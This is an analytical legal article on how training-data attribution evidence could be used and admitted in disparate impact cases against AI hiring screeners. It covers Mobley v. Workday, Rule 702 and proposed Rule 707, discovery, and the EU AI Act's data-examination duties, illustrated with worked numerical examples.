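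In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) worry more that the Supreme Court will read the Constitution as forbidding the attention to group outcomes that disparate impact law depends on. They describe a lending model that never sees an applicant's race but learns from where people shop, bank and live. Because these things are linked to race, the model can produce racial disparities without anyone intending it. They consider disparate impact the main legal framework that can deal with this, but they also call its statutory foundations "rickety".

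That would threaten the search for less discriminatory algorithms, because choosing the model with the smaller racial disparity from two equally accurate ones means taking group outcomes into account. Both Banks and colleagues and Kim and Eisler could therefore be right, since an algorithm's disparity might be easy to measure and an employer might still not be able to act on it lawfully.

### Are algorithms really consistent?

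Kim and Eisler's claim about consistency is reasonable for one version of a model with one set of settings. Even a language model whose answers are somewhat random can show a stable pattern over thousands of applications. But vendors update their products and customers configure them differently, so the same résumé may get different results in March and June, or from two employers on the same day.

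Kim and Eisler cite *Mobley* as a court describing an AI system as a "unified policy". That overstates the ruling, because Lin was assessing allegations and expressly left the question open. If Workday's tools learn from each employer's staff, they may partly resemble the separate managers in *Wal-Mart*. Each employer's version could still be tested, so the argument for consistency is stronger against a single employer than against a vendor with 11,500 customers.

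Pooling results across customers can also create a disparity that no single customer's results show. Suppose a vendor sells the hiring screener to two employers, one with a strict cut-off and the other with a lenient one. The screener treats men and women identically. If a larger share of the women apply to the strict employer, the pooled results will show women passing less often than men.

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate |
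|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 | 10% | 10% |
| Lenient cut-off | 250 of 500 | 100 of 200 | 50% | 50% |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 30% | 18% |

The combined figures have the same 12-point gap as the original example because more of the women applied to the strict employer. Neither employer has a gap of its own. Gaps at separate employers can also cancel out in the total. The same arithmetic applies to two versions of a model if the mix of applicants changed at about the time of the update.

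An expert can avoid this mistake by comparing men and women within each employer and version, then combining the differences. As Lin pointed out, statistics can prove the net effect of a policy whose impact varies, but a net figure is persuasive only if the calculation accounts for customers' settings. The comparison also requires a record of which version and settings were used to assess each application. If the vendor did not keep one, an expert could still test the current software, but it might not be the software that rejected the claimants.

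## Where could attribution evidence help in court, and would it be admitted?

Attribution evidence could help either side in a disparate impact case, depending on the issue in dispute. However, no stage of the case requires anyone to trace a model's bias to its training data.

| Issue | How the claimant might use it | How the defendant might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie case | Not needed | To argue that she should have challenged one part of the screener |
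| Outside inequality | To show that the employer's own past decisions widened the gap | To show that most of the gap remains without those decisions |
| Business necessity | To find doubtful labels behind a validation study | To show that the doubtful labels hardly affect the screener |
| Less discriminatory alternative | To find a promising change to the training data | To show that the change makes the screener worse at its job |
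| Vendor or employer | Rarely needed | To pass the cost to the other company under their contract |
| Intent | To support evidence of what managers knew | To show that suspicious records made no difference |
| Remedy | To choose which records to remove or correct | To argue for a smaller award |

### The first showing

A woman challenging the screener needs only the selection rates to show a 12-point gap. Her case would be harder if she instead challenged the use of the old office's records, because she would need an expert to demonstrate a smaller disparity. In the experiment with 20 seeds, removing those records narrowed the gap from 12 points to 7, so she could attribute only 5 points to them.

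An employer might try to force her into this position. Title VII requires claimants to identify a particular practice, and the employer could argue that retraining can separate the effect of the records from the rest of the screener. Her best reply is that the screener is a step in the hiring process, while the records only help explain why it works as it does.

A claimant also couldn't run an attribution study before suing, because the employer has the data. A federal complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and she usually has to write it before she can demand any documents. Mahon Scoles (2026), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, considers this requirement the biggest hurdle in housing claims over biased AI, ahead of getting information about the system later. In the complaint, a claimant can allege that the data were biased, as Mobley did against Workday, but she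 can't yet measure the effect.

### When the employer blames outside inequality

The employer might argue that the gap exists because women in the applicant pool have had more career breaks. This would probably fail in the Fourth Circuit even if it were true. In a court that follows the Fifth Circuit's narrower view, the claimant would want to show that the employer created at least part of the disparity.

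The retraining experiment would help her do that. The applicants and their career breaks were the same in every run, but the gap was 5 points wider when the training data included the old office's decisions. Those decisions were the employer's own, so it can't easily describe their effect as a disparity it did not create.

The employer could cite the remaining 7 points, but the experiment doesn't show where they came from. They might reflect career breaks, prejudice in other offices or the design of the screener. The employer could also remove each office's records in turn and report that no single office matters much. That would prove little if several offices had the same habits.

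This evidence may also come too late. Mahon Scoles reports that claimants in some circuits struggle to survive a motion to dismiss when a disparity arises from existing demographic patterns. If the judge dismisses the case, the claimant never gets the data she needs to answer the employer's argument. Mahon Scoles also expects the Supreme Court to narrow housing claims significantly if it takes up the disagreement between the circuits.

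### Flawed labels in a validation study

Flawed labels can make a biased screener look accurate. Suppose an employer trains a screener on supervisors' ratings of 100 men and 100 women. Half of each group are good workers. The supervisors give good ratings to all 50 good men but only 30 of the 50 good women, and poor ratings to everyone else. The screener learns to reproduce these ratings exactly.

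| Compared with | Correct predictions | Good men identified | Good women identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings | 200 of 200 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 30 |
| Actual work | 180 of 200 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

A validation study that used the ratings would find the screener perfect. Attribution scores could not reveal the problem either, because they measure how much a rating affects the model, not whether the rating is fair. But they could help an expert decide which ratings to check first by identifying the ones that lowered women's scores most. Independent reviewers could then compare those ratings with sales figures, completed work or other evidence of performance.

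The employer could reply by retraining the screener without the disputed ratings. If the scores barely changed, the flaw in the ratings would matter less to how the screener works, but it would still matter to the validation study if that study used the same ratings to judge the result.

### Offering an alternative without explaining the bias

A claimant can offer a less discriminatory model without knowing what made the first one biased, because the court compares what the two models do. For example, the claimant could offer a screener retrained without the old office's records. If it selects equally good workers and narrows the gap from 12 points to 7, the claimant doesn't need to prove why the gap shrank.

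The alternative might be a screener trained on the same records with a different seed. In the example with five seeds, the gaps ranged from 9 to 13 points. The claimant could propose the screener with the 9-point gap if it were as good at finding capable workers as the one in use, which had a 12-point gap.

Mahon Scoles cites a 2024 article by Black and co-workers, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, which discusses research suggesting that alternatives with a similar error rate nearly always exist. This is plausible because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. For example, two screeners could each make 200 mistakes when assessing the same 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but misjudge different people.

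| | Qualified women rejected | Qualified men rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screener | 120 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Second screener | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 |

If both screeners accept the same unqualified people, the second selects 40 more women and 40 fewer men, which makes the selection-rate gap 8 points smaller with the same error rate. The qualified men it rejects would have a reasonable complaint, so a better alternative would reject fewer qualified women without rejecting more qualified men.

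It can be hard to prove that an alternative model is as good as the original. The employer knows how well its employees have worked but not how well the rejected applicants would have worked, and the two models disagree about those applicants. An expert who tries hundreds of models may also pick one that happened to suit the test applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that comparisons made without fresh data run into basic problems, and that the law will need a standard of reasonableness as well as a formula. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view, these doubts could defeat a plaintiff's case, because the employer would win whenever the alternative's effectiveness was reasonably debatable.

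Knowing the cause could still make an alternative easier to defend. An employer might object that choosing a model for its results among women is itself sex discrimination. That objection would be stronger against an expert who trained 1,000 models and chose the one with the smallest gap than against an expert who removed records because reviewers had found them unreliable. The second expert would have a reason unrelated to anyone's sex, although the court might ask whether the reviewers examined other offices' records with the same care.

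### Vendor or employer?

Attribution could help divide responsibility when an employer fine-tunes a vendor's model on its own records. Suppose an expert trains screeners with two vendors' models and two sets of hiring records, and measures the following gaps.

| | Employer's records | Records from a comparison employer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | 12 points | 7 points |
| Another vendor's model | 9 points | 4 points |

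Changing the records narrows the gap by 5 points with either model, and changing the model narrows it by 3 points with either set of records, so the two effects add up. When effects don't add up, there is no unique way to divide the total reduction between the records and the model from the experiment alone.

Even a clean division might not affect who is liable to the claimant. CoreLogic won because the property manager controlled the decision, and the court didn't need to consider training data. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives employers no right to contribution, so an employer that loses can't use the statute to make others who helped cause the discrimination pay a share. The 5 and 3 points are therefore more likely to matter in a separate contract dispute between the employer and the vendor, for instance if the vendor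 had promised to cover losses that its model caused.

### Intent

Attribution measures how records affected a model, but intent depends on what people knew and wanted. A large effect would prove very little about intent if nobody knew about it. An email in which a manager proposed adding the old office's records to keep women out would be strong evidence of intent, even if the records had no effect.

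An attribution report could become evidence of what managers knew if they read it before deploying the screener. Knowledge alone is usually not enough to prove intentional discrimination, as Judge Lin held when she dismissed those claims against Workday. The report would also matter at the previous stage, because an employer that knew about a workable alternative and kept the original screener has come close to refusing the alternative.

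### How much should the remedy cover?

The employer has a financial reason to argue that the data caused only part of the gap. Suppose that interviewers would have kept hiring half of the women they saw, and that there were enough jobs for all of them.

| Assumption | Women who pass the screener | Women hired | Extra women hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 180 | 90 | – |
| No old office records | 230 | 115 | 25 |
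| Same selection rate as men | 300 | 150 | 60 |

The employer could argue that back pay should cover 25 jobs, because the old office's records were the only proven flaw. The claimants would ask for 60, because the unlawful practice was using the screener, not using those records. The claimants have the better argument if the court found the whole screener unlawful. The employer's figure makes more sense if the court found that a screener trained on the other 8,000 records would have been lawful.

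Attribution could help the employer decide which data to correct for future applicants, but a court should insist on testing the retrained model. Sometimes a regulator may not ask how much the data mattered. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid required the company to delete the photographs its facial recognition system had collected and the algorithms developed from them.

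### Would attribution pass Rule 702?

No court appears to have ruled on whether attribution evidence is admissible in a discrimination case, so any answer is a prediction from the general rules of evidence. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets each of the rule's conditions.

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
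- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that a 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text because many courts had been admitting doubtful testimony and leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give it. Under this standard, a judge can exclude an influence score if the evidence of its accuracy is weak.

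In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court listed factors for judging whether a scientific method is reliable. A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor.

| Factor | Influence scores | Datamodels | Direct retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, with mixed results for neural networks | Yes, by predicting the outputs of models not used to fit them | It is the test for the other two |
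| Is the error rate known? | Rarely, for a gap between groups | The expert can measure it on further subsets of the data | The expert can calculate it from repeated runs |
| Have other scientists reviewed it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an ordinary controlled experiment |
| Do standards control its use? | None for choices such as damping | None for choices such as subset size | General standards for experiments apply |
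| Do researchers generally accept it? | As a research tool, but they dispute its accuracy | As a research tool, though few can afford it | Yes, as the usual benchmark |

Evidence from direct retraining has the best chance of being admitted, because the other side can repeat the experiment and its uncertainty is expressed in percentage points of the gap at issue in the case. The most likely objection is that the expert has not recreated the employer's training procedure. If the expert had to guess which records the employer used, or how it chose the cut-off, the judge could exclude even a careful experiment for lack of sufficient facts.

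A more basic problem is that influence scores may not fit the issue in the case, which *Daubert* also requires of expert evidence. A damped influence score estimates the effect of slightly adjusting the finished screener. An expert might present it as the effect of training without the old office's 2,000 records, which is a much larger change. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

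Published accuracy figures will seldom solve this, because they vary widely between models and most are rank correlations. An expert could instead measure the error for the screener in the case, for example by predicting the effect of removing each of ten other groups of records, retraining without each group, and comparing the predictions with the results. If the predictions were wrong by 1.5 points on average and never by more than 3, an estimate of 5 points for the old office would be useful evidence that its records had some effect, but an estimate of 1 point would be close to worthless.

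Anyone who can afford those retraining runs can also retrain the model without the old office's records, and would then have little need for the score. Scores are most useful when retraining is too expensive, but their error rate is also hardest to establish then.

Datamodels fall between the two. They can predict the actual selection-rate gap, and the expert can test them on models that weren't used to build them. They would fit the issue much better if the expert had included or excluded each office's data as a unit.

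An expert could also use influence scores without asking the court to rely on them. If the scores led the expert to test the old office's records and retraining confirmed the effect, the expert's opinion would rest on the retraining. The other side could still ask how many groups of records the expert had tested before finding one with a large effect.

In the United States, attribution evidence could be admitted more easily in Title VII disparate impact claims, because a judge decides them without a jury, and judges tend to apply Rule 702 less strictly when they have no jury to protect from unreliable evidence. Some state courts follow a different rule. New York's, for example, mainly ask whether scientists in the field generally accept a new method, which would favour retraining over influence scores.

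### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The comment period closed in February 2026. Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts.

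The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote proposed Rule 707 in May 2026 but did not publish the new version for comment. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule would still take time, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years from taking effect.

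The delay makes little difference to attribution evidence, because a party would almost certainly present it through an expert, and Rule 702 already covers experts who rely on AI. Rule 707 would matter if an employer tried to introduce a list of "most influential records" from a commercial dashboard through a manager who didn't know how the software worked. The rewritten rule would normally require an expert to explain the list, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests.

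The draft note that accompanies the rule gives a good idea of what a sceptical judge might ask, though it is not law. It suggests considering whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the process. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a random 1% of the data almost perfectly, but that would be weak validation for a case that involves removing a fifth of the records, all from one office. The note also says that courts should usually reject a process nobody can explain, unless other evidence shows that its error rate is low.

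### What an expert needs from the employer

The amount of information an expert needs depends on the issue.

| Task | What the expert needs |
|---|---|
| Measure the gap | Each applicant's sex and result, and the version and settings of the screener |
| Test an alternative | The applications, evidence of later job performance, and data on which to train |
| Retrain without certain records | The full training data, with its sources and labels, and the code and settings for preparing it and training the model |
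| Explain the screener in use | All of the above, plus the starting parameters, data order, other random choices and software versions |

Methods that follow the training run may also need checkpoints, including the optimiser's running averages. The training data must be the version the developer used, because a hiring database may have changed several times since then.

Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can demand information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, a process called discovery. Companies have no blanket right to withhold trade secrets, but a judge can restrict how they disclose them. For example, the judge could let only the experts see the model, on a secure computer that prevents copying. Mahon Scoles argues that these rules have worked well with AI and that fears about secret algorithms are overstated.

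That optimism is more convincing for selection rates than for checkpoints. Because a claimant doesn't have to explain the bias, the employer can object that billions of training records are irrelevant to her case or cost too much to produce. Her request would be stronger if she linked it to a point in dispute, such as a less discriminatory alternative or the labels in a validation study. The objection becomes much weaker if the employer's expert relies on attribution, because the expert's report must disclose the facts and data considered, and the claimant needs the same materials to test the result. Interested parties may also be able to distort attribution scores, which is another reason to let the other side repeat the calculation.

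If the employer bought the screener, it may not have the materials. The claimant can then subpoena the vendor, but a judge may refuse to enforce a demand for trade secrets unless the claimant shows a substantial need for them. An expert might avoid this problem by letting the vendor keep the model and run agreed tests under supervision.

Some of the records needed for attribution may no longer exist. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can impose penalties if it then loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them. If the developer never saved the random seed, or routinely deleted the checkpoints a year before anyone complained, the judge may have no grounds for a penalty. An expert could still retrain the model with new seeds and report the average effect of the training data in question, but could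 not say how that data affected the particular screener that rejected the claimant.

### The European duty to look at the data

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to trace bias, because it makes them examine their data whether or not anyone has sued. Article 10 applies to AI systems trained on data that the Act classes as high-risk, including most systems for screening job applicants. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties cover where the data came from, how people labelled it and what the developer assumes it measures. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

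This would draw attention to problems that a disparate impact claimant can ignore. A developer reviewing the health algorithm would have had to state the assumption that medical costs measure medical need. With the hiring records, a developer could have compared the offices and seen that the old one accepted 2% of women while the others accepted 22%.

The second check takes a few minutes and needs only the data, not attribution. Article 10 doesn't require developers to estimate how many points each source adds to a gap or to retrain without suspect records. Attribution would help them decide which biases in the data are likely to lead to discrimination, and retraining would show whether a correction had worked. But a developer could probably comply by running simpler checks, documenting them and acting on the results.

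Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment gives developers and users of AI a wider legal basis for processing such data when strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias.

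The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into certain products that other EU laws already regulate, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Developers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but by October 2026 the EU had published only one, on quality management. Developers still lack an official standard for how thoroughly they must examine their data for bias.
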